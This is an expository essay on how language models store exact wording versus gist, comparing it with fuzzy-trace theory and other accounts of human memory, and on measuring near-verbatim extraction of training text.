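# Verbatim and gist storage in language models and the faithfulness of recall

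## Exact wording, meaning and recall in a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. After training on a very large body of writing, it can reproduce some passages word for word, and it can also answer questions about the content of that writing without quoting it. People can do both too, and fuzzy-trace theory, one account of human memory, holds that they store a text's wording and its gist as separate traces. Whether language models do something similar is relevant to a familiar fault in their output, in which a fluent quotation follows a real source closely but gets a name, a date or a number wrong.

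Take an invented sentence from an invented local history:

> The Ostrey Bridge opened to carts on 9 May 1847, and the ferrymen, who had fought it for eleven years, rowed out to watch.

Suppose a model met this sentence in training and a user later asks for it. The output might be any of these:

- An exact quote, identical to the original down to the last comma.
- A correct paraphrase: "Carts could cross at Ostrey from 9 May 1847. The ferry crews had opposed the bridge for eleven years, and they took their boats out to see it open."
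- A near-quote: "The Ostrey Bridge opened to carts on 9 May 1849, and the ferrymen, who had fought it for eleven years, rowed out to watch."

The near-quote is much closer to the original character by character, but the paraphrase is more useful to someone who needs to know when the bridge opened.

### How a model produces a passage

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, though a rare name like "Ostrey" will probably split into two or three. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, the program turns each input token into a list of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

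A language model's weights are the numbers its layers use to compute. During training, the model predicts text one token at a time, and after each miss the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Whatever the model keeps from its training text is stored in these weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per weight, which leaves no room for a full copy of the text. The usual design also has no separate part for memory. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) points out that if these models have a memory at all, it is only in a functional sense, inferred from their behavior.

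Picking the token is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, often from a shortlist of the likeliest tokens. Either way, the probabilities multiply. For a passage of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ after a prompt $p$,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid p) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid p,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

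Exact quotation is hard because a single wrong token makes the quotation inexact. The Ostrey sentence is about 30 tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.74. If each token has a probability of 0.9, which is still high, the probability of the whole sentence drops to 0.04.

The near-quote and the exact quote have the same token probabilities up to the last digit of the year. If the model gives 0.5 to the token that completes 1847 and 0.3 to the one that completes 1849, and the rest of the sentence is equally likely after both, the near-quote is three-fifths as probable as the exact quote. It is also very likely far more probable than any single paraphrase. However, there are hundreds of correct paraphrases, and the chance of producing any one of them is the sum of their probabilities, which can be large even when each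 is tiny. With these numbers, greedy decoding gives 1847 every time. If the two numbers were swapped, it would give 1849 every time, and the sentence would read just as smoothly.

A passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows the same thing in a real model. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave the opening of the passage to Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, and computed the probability of several continuations when each token is sampled from the 40 most likely. The exact continuation had a probability of 0.143, or about one in seven. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different continuation, which had a probability of 0.148.

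### Recall from weights and recall from the prompt

A model can recall the Ostrey sentence from its weights or from its prompt. In recall from weights, the prompt does not contain the source text, so the model has only what it learned in training. In recall from the prompt, the source text is there because the user pasted in the page or a search tool fetched it. Reading a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the temporary values that the layers compute, which are discarded when the conversation ends.

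If the prompt contained a sentence, a model's exact quote of it is therefore not evidence that the model memorized it in training. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) showed this with a deliberately trivial test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data, 3,000 passages from its training text and 3,000 from elsewhere, and told it to repeat them. It reproduced both sets at the same rate.

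The routes can also conflict. Training text may give 1847 while an inaccurate web page in the prompt gives 1849. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on such conflicts, mostly over the capitals of countries. Models tended to favour the memorized answer when they were larger or when training text often mentioned the place in question, but rephrasing the question alone could change a model's reliance on memorized knowledge by up to 80 percentage points. A wrong year in a near-quote may therefore come from the weights or from the page, and a reader cannot tell which from the output alone.

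### Verbatim, factual and stylistic memorization

Research on what language models keep from training often divides it into two kinds. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as literal reproduction of training data and factual associations that a question can bring out without the original text. Exact quotes and paraphrases fit clearly into this division, but near-quotes have no obvious place in it.

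Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, a dataset of invented events for studying memorization, use three categories:

- Verbatim memorization: the model reproduces a contiguous run of training tokens perfectly.
- Factual memorization: the output has the same meaning and factual content as a training text, in completely different words.
- Stylistic memorization: the surface form resembles a training text, but the meaning or factual content differs.

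The near-quote best fits stylistic memorization, because its wording is similar to the original sentence but its content differs. It isn't verbatim memorization of the sentence, because one token is wrong. It also isn't factual memorization, both because nearly all the words are the same and because the date is false.

The near-quote fits stylistic memorization a little loosely, because it is much closer to its source than the examples Kirchenbauer and colleagues give, which are formatting and overused words and phrases. It contains two verbatim runs, one on each side of the wrong digit, and most of what it states about the bridge is true. Many researchers would count it as memorized, because they allow for small differences by setting a limit on edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The distance here is 1, so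 the near-quote would pass any test that allows an edit, whether the wrong token was a digit or a comma. That is reasonable for studying copyright, but such a test doesn't distinguish an error that changes a fact from one that changes only punctuation, and that difference is crucial for judging whether a quotation is faithful.

### Three hypotheses

There are three main candidates for the arrangement of weights that produces all three recalls. They differ most clearly in how the model should behave after a researcher damages part of it, for instance by setting a group of weights to zero.

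**(a) Separate stores.** Under this hypothesis, some weights hold the wording of the Ostrey sentence, and others hold the information that the bridge opened on 9 May 1847. Damage to the wording store should prevent the exact quote but leave the paraphrase intact. Damage to the meaning store should leave the model able to recite the sentence but unable to say what year carts first crossed when asked in other words. This two-way pattern, called a double dissociation, is the result that would most favour (a). The near-quote fits this hypothesis somewhat poorly, because an intact meaning store should supply the right year when the wording store fails, although the two stores might not work together.

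A network can be designed to keep memorized text more separate from its general language ability. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) gave each repeated training sequence an identifier that activated its own set of neurons, which made the memorized content easier to remove without harming general language ability. In their controlled experiments, ordinary training entangled memorized natural text with general language ability.

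**(b) One predictive system.** On this view, the model has no separate mechanisms for wording and meaning. The same computation produces both, and the model quotes a passage exactly when it strongly favors one token, the correct one, at every step. Much of the case for this view comes from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024). A Stanford AI Lab post on the same work examines the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which ends "thank you very much". The researchers replaced internal values of the model with values from unrelated prompts to trace which earlier words each memorized word depended on. The word "thank" depended on the name Dursley, through fairly abstract features in a middle layer. The word "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", so any competent model of English could have predicted it. Prompts that placed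 a Weasley family in Privet Drive produced the same continuation. The model may therefore store only some of the words of a "verbatim" passage and fill in the rest from its general knowledge of the language.

If (b) is right, no damage can remove quotation cleanly. Quotation, paraphrase and ordinary fluency should decline together, with the hardest task failing first.

That last clause makes (b) harder to refute than it looks. Suppose some general damage lowers the probability of every correct token from 0.99 to 0.95. The probability of producing the exact 30-token quote falls from 0.74 to 0.21, while the probability of a correct two-token answer about the date falls only from 0.98 to 0.90. The model would seem to have lost the wording but kept the meaning, even though the damage affected every token equally, so a loss of quotation alone is weak evidence for separate stores.

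Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. (Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current position.) When they chose the heads at random, the number of passages the model could recite fell from 5,540 to 330, but the damage was general: perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10 to 147. When they chose heads that weren't needed for ordinary prediction, the number of passages still fell, to 473, while perplexity improved slightly. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of (b). But they did not test factual recall, so the result doesn't distinguish between (a) and the remaining candidate.

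A language model uses the same layers to recall wording and meaning, but recalling wording depends more on weights that serve only a few texts. Reciting a sentence from a particular local history requires a lot of information specific to that text. Stating a fact requires less, and how much less depends on how many texts mention it, while writing grammatical English requires hardly any.

The main support comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated how sensitive a model's predictions are, averaged over a large sample of text, to small changes along different directions in its weights. This average is high for directions that many texts use and very low for directions that matter to only a few. They then deleted the low-ranking directions from three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. The edited model kept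 3 to 16% of its verbatim recall. It kept 74 to 86% of its original score on factual questions answered from the weights, 93 to 99% when the source was in the prompt, and 95 to 106% on logical reasoning. Accuracy barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for who runs a given company.

Under (c), removing narrow weights should eliminate the exact quote first. It should also put the date in the paraphrase at risk if few texts mention the Ostrey Bridge, but not if thousands do. Hypothesis (a) gives no reason for the number of texts to matter in this way, since rare and common facts would be in the same meaning store, which damage to the wording would not affect. Hypothesis (c) does not predict the other half of a double dissociation, in which a model recites a passage perfectly after losing even well-known facts. The near-quote is less puzzling under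 (c) than under (a), because the frame of the sentence draws partly on patterns common to many texts, while the year may depend on only one.

### Separate storage and separate behaviour

All three hypotheses are about storage, meaning which weights hold what, while the three recalls are behaviour. Inferring storage from behaviour can go wrong in two ways. As the arithmetic under (b) showed, a single system can behave after damage as if it had two stores. A model with separate stores might also never show it in normal use, if both contributed to every sentence it wrote.

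A language model may still store a fact that it can no longer recall when questioned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model on new facts one after another by repeating a statement of each. For some earlier facts, the model could no longer answer any test question, yet the statements of those facts kept about 69% of the rise in log-probability they had gained from the original training. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact the model had learned.

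Wording can survive in the same way. The Stanford researchers tested methods meant to make a model forget particular passages. After one of these treatments, the model no longer continued a Shakespeare sonnet from its usual opening, but it did continue correctly when the prompt reached further into the poem.

The same caution applies when the damage is very precise. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) zeroed a tiny set of parameters in the Pythia models, a family of open research models. This stopped the models from reciting memorized text but had little effect on how well they predicted comparable text they had not memorized. In models of up to a billion parameters, intervening on a single attention head was enough. That head may store the wording, but it is a small place to keep dozens of unrelated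 passages, and it may instead help carry wording stored elsewhere to the output. Eichin and colleagues leave open how the intervention affects the models' other predictions, including factual recall.

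## How people remember wording and meaning

Psychologists can't inspect a person's memory directly, so they infer what it holds from what the person later gets right and wrong. In most of their experiments, people forget the wording of a text sooner than its meaning. Psychologists still disagree about whether this requires two kinds of memory, and their disagreement closely resembles the one between hypotheses (a) and (b) for language models.

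### Losing the words and keeping the sense

Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, had people read a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts" twice, then write it out from memory about fifteen minutes later and again after longer delays, in a few cases years later. The retellings that Bartlett printed in *Remembering* (1932) grew shorter and more English, with canoes becoming boats and seal hunting becoming fishing. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from a general impression of it. But the delays were irregular, and he didn't score wording and meaning separately, so the retellings can't show which people forgot first.

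In 1967, Jacqueline Sachs found that listeners forget a sentence's wording sooner than its meaning. Ninety-six people listened to 24 recorded passages and, after each one, judged whether a test sentence was identical to one in the passage or slightly changed. One original read "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist." A change of meaning made Galileo the sender, while changes of form put the sentence into the passive or moved the phrases around. When the test came immediately, listeners caught every kind of change. After another 80 syllables of the passage, roughly twenty seconds of speech, their accuracy on changes of form was close to chance, but they still caught changes of meaning.

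In 1971, John Bransford and Jeffery Franks tested whether people would think they had heard sentences that were actually new to them. They split "The ants in the kitchen ate the sweet jelly which was on the table" into four simple ideas, such as that the jelly was sweet. Participants heard sentences that combined one, two or three of these ideas, mixed in with pieces of other stories. On a later test, they were most confident of having heard the full four-idea sentence, even though they never had. They were less confident about sentences with fewer ideas, and whether they had really heard a sentence made little difference. They did reject sentences that mixed ideas from different stories.

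The most widely used procedure works with single words. It is called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, after James Deese, who devised it in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived it in 1995. Researchers have since given it to language models as well. People study a list of words related to *chair*, such as *table, sit, legs, couch, desk, recliner*, but *chair* itself is missing. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* (Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues, 2022) reports that people typically recall the missing word about 50% of the time and falsely recognize it close to 80% of the time. People often make the error even after being warned about it. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* (Abadie and Rousselle, 2023) cites an experiment in which false recognition reached 81% and people said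 they specifically remembered the missing word 58% of the time, as often as they did for words they had studied.

All but the first of these experiments rely mainly on recognition, in which participants judge words supplied by the experimenter. Quoting is harder because the speaker has to produce the words unaided. Someone who can't tell the original from a paraphrase is very unlikely to quote it accurately, and recognizing the original doesn't guarantee being able to quote it.

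### Fuzzy-trace theory

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory partly to challenge the view, associated with Bartlett, that memory keeps only the gist. In their theory, a person who reads the Ostrey sentence forms two kinds of memory trace at about the same time. The verbatim trace holds the exact words, along with details of the occasion. The gist trace holds what the sentence meant to the reader, perhaps that a bridge opened in the 1840s and put the ferrymen out of work.

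The claim that verbatim and gist traces form in parallel conflicts with the integration hypothesis, which holds that readers work out the gist from the stored wording when they need it. If that hypothesis were right, people who had lost the exact details should also do worse on the gist. *More gist, better math* (Obidziński, Bażela and Hohol, 2025) cites research in which children's recall of exact numbers was unrelated to whether they remembered the gist of the same information. Sachs's result is also evidence against a gist that depends on stored wording, since listeners still knew the meaning when they could no longer recognize the form. However, it fits equally well with a person deriving the meaning from the words in the first second or two and then forgetting the words.

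People also retrieve verbatim and gist traces separately, and the cue affects which one they retrieve. The original sentence is the best cue for its own verbatim trace, while a paraphrase or a question about the topic is more likely to bring back the gist. Verbatim traces also fade faster, so people rely more on gist as time passes. As a result, a false memory can outlast a true one. A child who correctly accepts a sentence at first may be relying on a verbatim trace that soon fades, while one who wrongly accepts a similar sentence is relying on gist, which lasts. *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* reports three experiments with 5- and 8-year-olds whose results fitted this prediction.

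Both traces make a person more likely to accept a true test item, but they have opposite effects when the item is false but similar. Suppose someone who read the Ostrey sentence now sees the version with 1849. The gist trace makes the new version seem familiar. If the reader also retrieves the verbatim trace, they can reject the new version because they remember that the original date was 1847. Brainerd and Reyna call this recollection rejection.

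A strong gist sometimes produces phantom recollection, a vivid memory of an event that never took place, so vividness is poor evidence that a quotation is accurate. Abadie and Rousselle give the example of a person who remembers hearing the word *music* as the second word on a list that did not contain it. Phantom recollection happens mostly when many studied items share one meaning and the test item is an excellent cue for that meaning, as in the DRM lists.

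### Exact numbers and names

Fuzzy-trace theory treats exact numbers as verbatim information, like exact wording. Obidziński and colleagues describe the verbatim trace of a number as its precise value and the gist as a general sense of how large it is. The gist also includes relations such as "more", "most" or "some rather than none". The exact sequence of letters in a word is verbatim information, so the spelling of an unfamiliar name such as Ostrey is too.

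Broniatowski and Reyna use a standard decision problem to explain the distinction. A disease threatens 600 people. One program will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In exact numbers the programs are equal, because each saves 200 people on average. In gist they differ, because the first saves some people, while the second may save some or none. Reyna uses this difference to explain why most people choose the sure option.

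In research on language models, the correct paraphrase of the Ostrey sentence, which gives 9 May 1847 in new words, counts as memory for a fact rather than for wording. In fuzzy-trace terms, however, a person who wrote that paraphrase would have lost most of the sentence's wording but kept one verbatim detail, the date. Somebody who remembered only the gist would more likely write that the bridge opened "some time in the 1840s", and would probably lose "rowed out to watch" as well. To produce the near-quote, which has nearly every word right but the year wrong, a person would have to remember much of the wording and replace the forgotten year with a plausible one, so this kind of error is not typical of human gist memory.

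Even within psychology, how much detail "gist" includes depends on the materials. In *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm for the Measurement of Gist and Verbatim Memory*, Stahl and Klauer (2008) used pairs such as *barber* and *hairdresser*, where the gist is the occupation and the verbatim memory is which word appeared. They also used pairs such as *hammer* and *saw*, where the gist is only the category of tools, so a person who remembers the gist may still not know which tool it was.

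### Measuring the two traces

Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin introduced the conjoint-recognition model in 1999 to estimate how often people use verbatim and gist traces. Participants study some items and then judge three kinds of probe: targets, which they studied; related probes, which are new but share a target's gist; and unrelated probes. The experimenter tells group T to accept only targets, group R to accept only related probes, and group T+R to accept both.

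Stahl and Klauer set out the steps for each probe. When a target brings back its own verbatim trace, with probability $V_t$, the participant knows what it is and answers correctly. When it doesn't, it may still bring back the gist, with probability $G_t$, and the model assumes that the participant then accepts it under any instruction. Failing both, the participant guesses, and accepts with a probability $b$ that can differ between groups. For targets, the acceptance rates are

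$$
\begin{aligned}
P_T(\text{target}) &= V_t + (1-V_t)\,[\,G_t + (1-G_t)\,b_T\,]\\
P_R(\text{target}) &= (1-V_t)\,[\,G_t + (1-G_t)\,b_R\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

A related probe can bring back the verbatim trace of the target it resembles, with probability $V_r$. This leads group T to reject it and group R to accept it, so $V_r$ appears in the other line:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P_T(\text{related}) &= (1-V_r)\,[\,G_r + (1-G_r)\,b_T\,]\\
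P_R(\text{related}) &= V_r + (1-V_r)\,[\,G_r + (1-G_r)\,b_R\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

Group T+R should accept both kinds, so its verbatim term always counts towards acceptance. Unrelated probes bring back no memories, so their acceptance rate is $b$.

Now suppose that people read a chapter of local history and then judge sentences from it, related sentences with one number altered, and sentences about something else. These invented rates are the share of each kind that they accept:

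| Group | Original, 1847 | Altered, 1849 | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: accept originals only | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| R: accept altered only | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| T+R: accept both | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Guessing is 0.10 in every group, so subtracting one line from the other leaves only the verbatim term, which gives $V_t = 0.73 - 0.33 = 0.40$ and $V_r = 0.64 - 0.44 = 0.20$. Solving $0.33 = 0.60\,[G_t + 0.10\,(1-G_t)]$ gives a gist term $G_t$ of 0.50, and the same steps give 0.50 for $G_r$.

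If a month later the verbatim terms have dropped to 0.10 and 0.05 while gist and guessing haven't changed, group T will accept 60% of the originals and 52% of the altered sentences. The gap between them will have shrunk from 29 points to 7. People will accept the wrong year more often than before the delay, although they have learned nothing new about the bridge.

Later versions add more routes. In the nine-parameter model that Obidziński and colleagues use, a person who fails to retrieve a target's own trace may retrieve the trace of another, similar item and wrongly reject the target. With $I$ for retrieving the right trace, $E$ for this mistake, $S_t$ for gist and $b_v$ for guessing, the rate of accepting a target as identical becomes

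$$P = I + (1-I)(1-E)\,[\,S_t + (1-S_t)\,b_v\,].$$

The model also has a separate parameter for phantom recollection.

These models assume that both traces exist and measure them. The 1999 version has seven parameters for nine acceptance rates, so data can contradict it. Stahl and Klauer's simplified version, in which each participant labels every probe "target", "related" or "new", has six parameters for six free proportions and will fit nearly any result. They acknowledge this and treat the model as a measuring tool, not a complete theory of recognition. They support it with six studies that tested whether changes aimed at one process changed that process's parameter. They also doubt the older procedure, because some of their college students struggled with the instruction to accept only related probes.

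### Memory under load

The same method can show what happens when people cannot rehearse. In earlier working-memory experiments that Abadie and Rousselle describe, participants studied short lists and took a test seconds later. When the experimenters prevented them from silently repeating the words, false recognition of related words rose from 11.5% to 31%. The probability that a related word made participants remember the studied words fell from 39% to zero, while gist retrieval remained high, at 78%.

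Abadie and Rousselle then tested children aged 8 to 10 and young adults on lists of eight related words. During the few seconds before the test, half the participants judged aloud whether digits were odd or even, and the rest only pressed the spacebar when a digit appeared. Adults falsely recognized 47% of related words that weren't on the lists, and children 42%. This time the harder task didn't significantly change false recognition, so the effect of load isn't fully reliable. Phantom recollection accounted for half of the adults' false memories but only 16% of the children's.

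In both sets of experiments, the distraction came after people had taken in the words. The results are therefore good evidence that remembering gist for a few seconds takes less attention than remembering wording, but weaker evidence that people can extract gist while distracted. In the 2023 study, people were also told the theme before each list, which made the gist especially easy to get.

### Whether one store could do the same

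Douglas Hintzman's computer model MINERVA 2 stores every experience as a separate list of features, each marked +1, −1 or 0 for unknown, and has no gist traces. In a 1986 paper, Hintzman used it to show how a memory that stores only examples could behave as if it had also stored their common pattern. Psychologists still use the model. Huffman, Rollins and colleagues (2026), for example, ran it on 1,000 simulated participants to predict recognition of items studied once or three times.

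A probe $p$ makes contact with every stored trace $T_i$ at once. The model computes the similarity of each trace to the probe, cubes it so that close matches count far more than loose ones, and adds up the results:

$$s_i = \frac{p \cdot T_i}{n_i}, \qquad A_i = s_i^{\,3}, \qquad \text{familiarity} = \sum_i A_i .$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of features that are known in either the probe or the trace.

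Suppose a pattern has six features, all +1, and the model stores six examples, each with a different feature flipped to −1, but not the pattern itself. When the pattern is the probe, it matches each example on five features and mismatches on one, so each similarity is $4/6$. The cube of that is 0.296, and the six cubes add up to 1.78. A stored example matches its own trace perfectly, which contributes 1, but its similarity to each of the other five is only $2/6$, which contributes 0.037 each, for a total of 1.19. A probe with half the pattern's features flipped scores 0. The unseen pattern therefore seems more familiar than a stored example, much as the missing word *chair* does after its list.

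Deleting one example's trace lowers that example's familiarity from 1.19 to 0.19, but lowers the pattern's only from 1.78 to 1.48. An experimenter who saw these results in a person might well conclude that the verbatim trace had gone and the gist had survived, even though a single store produced both results.

MINERVA 2 can also return content by summing the stored traces, each weighted by its $A_i$. When the cue is the general pattern, the model returns that pattern, with all six features positive and equal. When the cue is an exact example, it returns that example, including its odd feature. So one set of traces can yield either wording or gist, depending on the cue. This means the experiments of Sachs and of Bransford and Franks can't settle on their own how people store wording and gist, though it doesn't show that human memory works like MINERVA 2.

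Recollection rejection is harder to explain with the model. A better match always adds familiarity, so an excellent memory of "1847" makes the 1849 version seem more familiar, when it should help a person reject it. The model needs a further step that recalls the original and compares it with the probe. Fuzzy-trace theory already includes that step, which is probably its biggest advantage over a model with a single store of examples.

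Toglia and colleagues describe the other main account of the word lists, activation-monitoring theory, as two processes. Reading *table* and *couch* activates those words in a network of associations, and the activation spreads to *chair* from nearly every word on the list. At the test, people check whether an active word was really on the list. This check is a form of source monitoring (deciding where a memory came from), and it sometimes fails. In two pilots, Toglia and colleagues showed pairs of letter strings and asked only whether both were words, with no list to learn. Participants later recognized the missing theme words about as often as the words they had seen. Spreading activation predicts this result, but the pilots had only eight and six participants.

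*The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* treats the two theories as compatible, and they might well complement each other for near-quotes. Gist can explain why a wrong year falls in the right decade. A strong association between 1849 and some other event could explain why a person says 1849 in particular, which gist can't easily explain.

Some results also make it less clear what gist is. *Representation of shared surface information and false memory for abstract versus concrete pictures* (Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński, 2023) tested memory for abstract shapes that resembled no animal or object. Each family consisted of distorted versions of a prototype that participants had not studied. If gist is purely meaning, these shapes should have none, yet the gist parameter still contributed to false recognition of the prototypes. MINERVA 2 would produce a similar result.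 After similar results with words spelled alike, Nieznański and colleagues had earlier proposed that gist traces also hold surface patterns that several items share. But different versions of the conjoint-recognition model led them to partly different conclusions, and a recent meta-analysis supports a third kind of trace for shared context.

Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, accepts fuzzy-trace theory's account of related words but finds the theory much less useful for explaining misinformation. In the classic misinformation experiments, people see an event, such as a car at a stop sign, and later read a question that mentions a yield sign. Some then report a yield sign. Both memories have the same gist, a road sign at a junction, so the conflict is between two specific details, and the distinction between detail and gist does little to explain it. Fuzzy-trace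 theory predicts that the suggestion will raise acceptance of the wrong sign more than it lowers acceptance of the right one, but so does any theory in which some people never noticed the original sign and learned only the later one.

Schooler therefore calls the word-list errors fuzzy memories and the misinformation errors false ones. A wrong year in a quotation could come from either kind of memory. The person might have remembered only "the 1840s" and guessed the year, or might have read the wrong year, 1849, in another book.

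Schooler also compares memory distinctions to toothbrushes, since every theorist has one and won't use anybody else's. Brainerd and Reyna link verbatim traces to vivid recollection and gist to a feeling of familiarity. George Mandler's older theory divides memory along similar lines but reverses these links, with surface information producing familiarity. Long, Johns and Jonathan take a view of written text closer to Mandler's. They propose that readers recognize single units of a text by familiarity and need recollection for the relations between them.

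### When people do keep the wording

People can remember a text verbatim for decades if they memorise the exact wording. In 1977 David Rubin asked Americans to write out texts such as the Preamble to the US Constitution, the 23rd Psalm and Hamlet's soliloquy. They mostly recalled them word for word from the beginning and then stopped, usually at the end of a phrase, and paraphrased little of the rest. Each phrase seems to cue the next. In verse, metre and rhyme also rule out many wrong words, but not those that fit the pattern.

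Students of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, learn to recite the text straight through and also in set patterns that repeat and reverse neighbouring words. The reversed versions make no sense as sentences, so the reciter can't rely on meaning to rebuild them. Performers without such training may be wrong about their own accuracy. Albert Lord reported in *The Singer of Tales* (1960) that Yugoslav epic singers sincerely claimed to repeat a song word for word, but recordings showed that they had recomposed it.

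People also sometimes remember the wording of ordinary speech. In a 1977 study, Janice Keenan, Brian MacWhinney and Deborah Mayhew recorded a research group's lunchtime discussion and later tested the participants, who could tell the original wording from paraphrases for jokes and personal remarks but not for neutral statements. Walter Kintsch and Elizabeth Bates found something similar with a lecture the same year. Two days later, students remembered asides and announcements better than statements on the topic, and after five days their memory for wording was much weaker. Sachs's listeners, who forgot the form of a sentence within seconds, had heard recorded passages that had nothing to do with them.

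These are still recognition tests, and people do worse when they have to quote speech unaided. They may not be trying to reproduce the exact words. Elizabeth Wade and Herbert Clark argued in 1993 that speakers use direct quotation to show what a remark was like, and include only the aspects that matter to them.

In June 1973 John Dean, a former White House lawyer, described his meetings with President Nixon to the Senate in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. Nixon had taped the meetings, and in 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts. He found that Dean's account of the meeting of 15 September 1972 was wrong in almost every detail, including what Nixon had said on greeting him, but that Dean was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up. Dean's account of a meeting the following March was closer to the tape, mainly where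 he repeated a warning he had prepared beforehand about a cancer on the presidency.

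## Measuring whether a passage is stored word for word

Researchers who have a language model's weights can calculate the probability that it will produce any given passage exactly. This lets them measure memory for wording much more finely than psychologists can in people. But a high probability doesn't prove that the model memorized the passage, because a good model of English can also predict some text it has never seen.

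### From a single output to a probability

The most common test splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each. A researcher gives the model the prefix $x$, uses greedy decoding to produce a continuation $\hat{y}$ as long as the suffix $y$, and counts the passage as extracted if

$$\hat{y} = y .$$

This test takes little compute, and developers often use it in the reports they publish with new models. But it only gives a pass or a fail, and a single different token is a fail. The *Great Gatsby* passage from Llama 1 13B fails because greedy decoding produced a slightly altered version, so it gets the same score as a passage that the model has no chance of producing.

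The probability of the exact suffix, $p(y \mid x)$, separates these two cases. Researchers can compute it without generating any text. They run the model once over the whole passage to get the probability of each suffix token given the tokens before it, then multiply these probabilities. For the *Gatsby* passage, the product is 0.1431.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a passage as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001. One success in a thousand tries sounds lenient, but for 50 tokens it is a demanding standard. The average probability per token (the geometric mean, since the probabilities multiply) has to be at least

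$$0.001^{1/50} \approx 0.87 .$$

Three tokens with a probability of 0.1 each are enough to lower the suffix's probability to the 0.001 threshold, even if the other 47 each have a probability of 1. The suffix can also differ from the model's most likely token in at most nine positions. A token that isn't the most likely one has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten of them would give the suffix a probability of at most 0.5¹⁰, which is just under 0.001.

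### Adding up the near-matches

A third measure also counts continuations that differ slightly from the original. It adds up the probabilities of every continuation $v$ whose edit distance $d$ from the true suffix is no more than a chosen limit $\varepsilon$:

$$p_{\varepsilon}(y \mid x) \;=\; \sum_{v \,:\, d(v,\,y)\,\le\,\varepsilon} P(v \mid x).$$

In the *Gatsby* example, the model produces the exact suffix about one time in seven. The greedy continuation, which is a near-match, has a probability of 0.1477, and another near-match has 0.0671. Together with the exact suffix, they total 0.3579. All the continuations that the researchers found within five edits of the exact suffix, including the suffix itself, total 0.716, so the model produces the passage exactly or nearly exactly at least five times in seven.

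The sum of the near-matches' probabilities is hard to compute exactly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. A researcher could estimate the sum by drawing random continuations and counting the near-matches, but a reliable estimate close to the 0.001 threshold takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues use a form of beam search instead. At each step, the search extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the best 20. At the last step it keeps all 800, and the researchers add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The total is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some near-matches. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

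They applied these measures to OLMo 2 32B, using the first 100 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data. The share of passages that passed depended heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Exact suffix only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The two figures in the bottom row come from the beam search. Calculating the exact suffix's probability directly gives a slightly higher rate, 1.61% instead of 1.42%. Of 5,000 Wikipedia pages created after the model's training data ended, only five passed any of the tests on any of the three OLMo 2 sizes. All five contained text that had been online for years, such as a stock description of how Philippine provincial boards are elected.

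Near-matches matter more in larger models, at least for *The Great Gatsby*. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues cut the novel into 13,390 passages and tested three sizes of Llama 2. In the 7B model, 76 passages passed only when near-matches counted. In the 70B model there were 1,606, and for 1,289 of them the exact wording had no recorded probability at all. (The passages overlap heavily, with a new one starting every 20 characters, so these aren't counts of separate stretches of text.)

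The typical edits were small. One passage, with a near-verbatim probability of 0.777, differed from the original by a space after a dash. Other edits were to spelling, punctuation or minor points of syntax. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues suggest that the models may have trained on several editions of the novel or learned the ordinary variation in written English. If the first explanation is right, some of these near-matches could be exact quotations from another edition.

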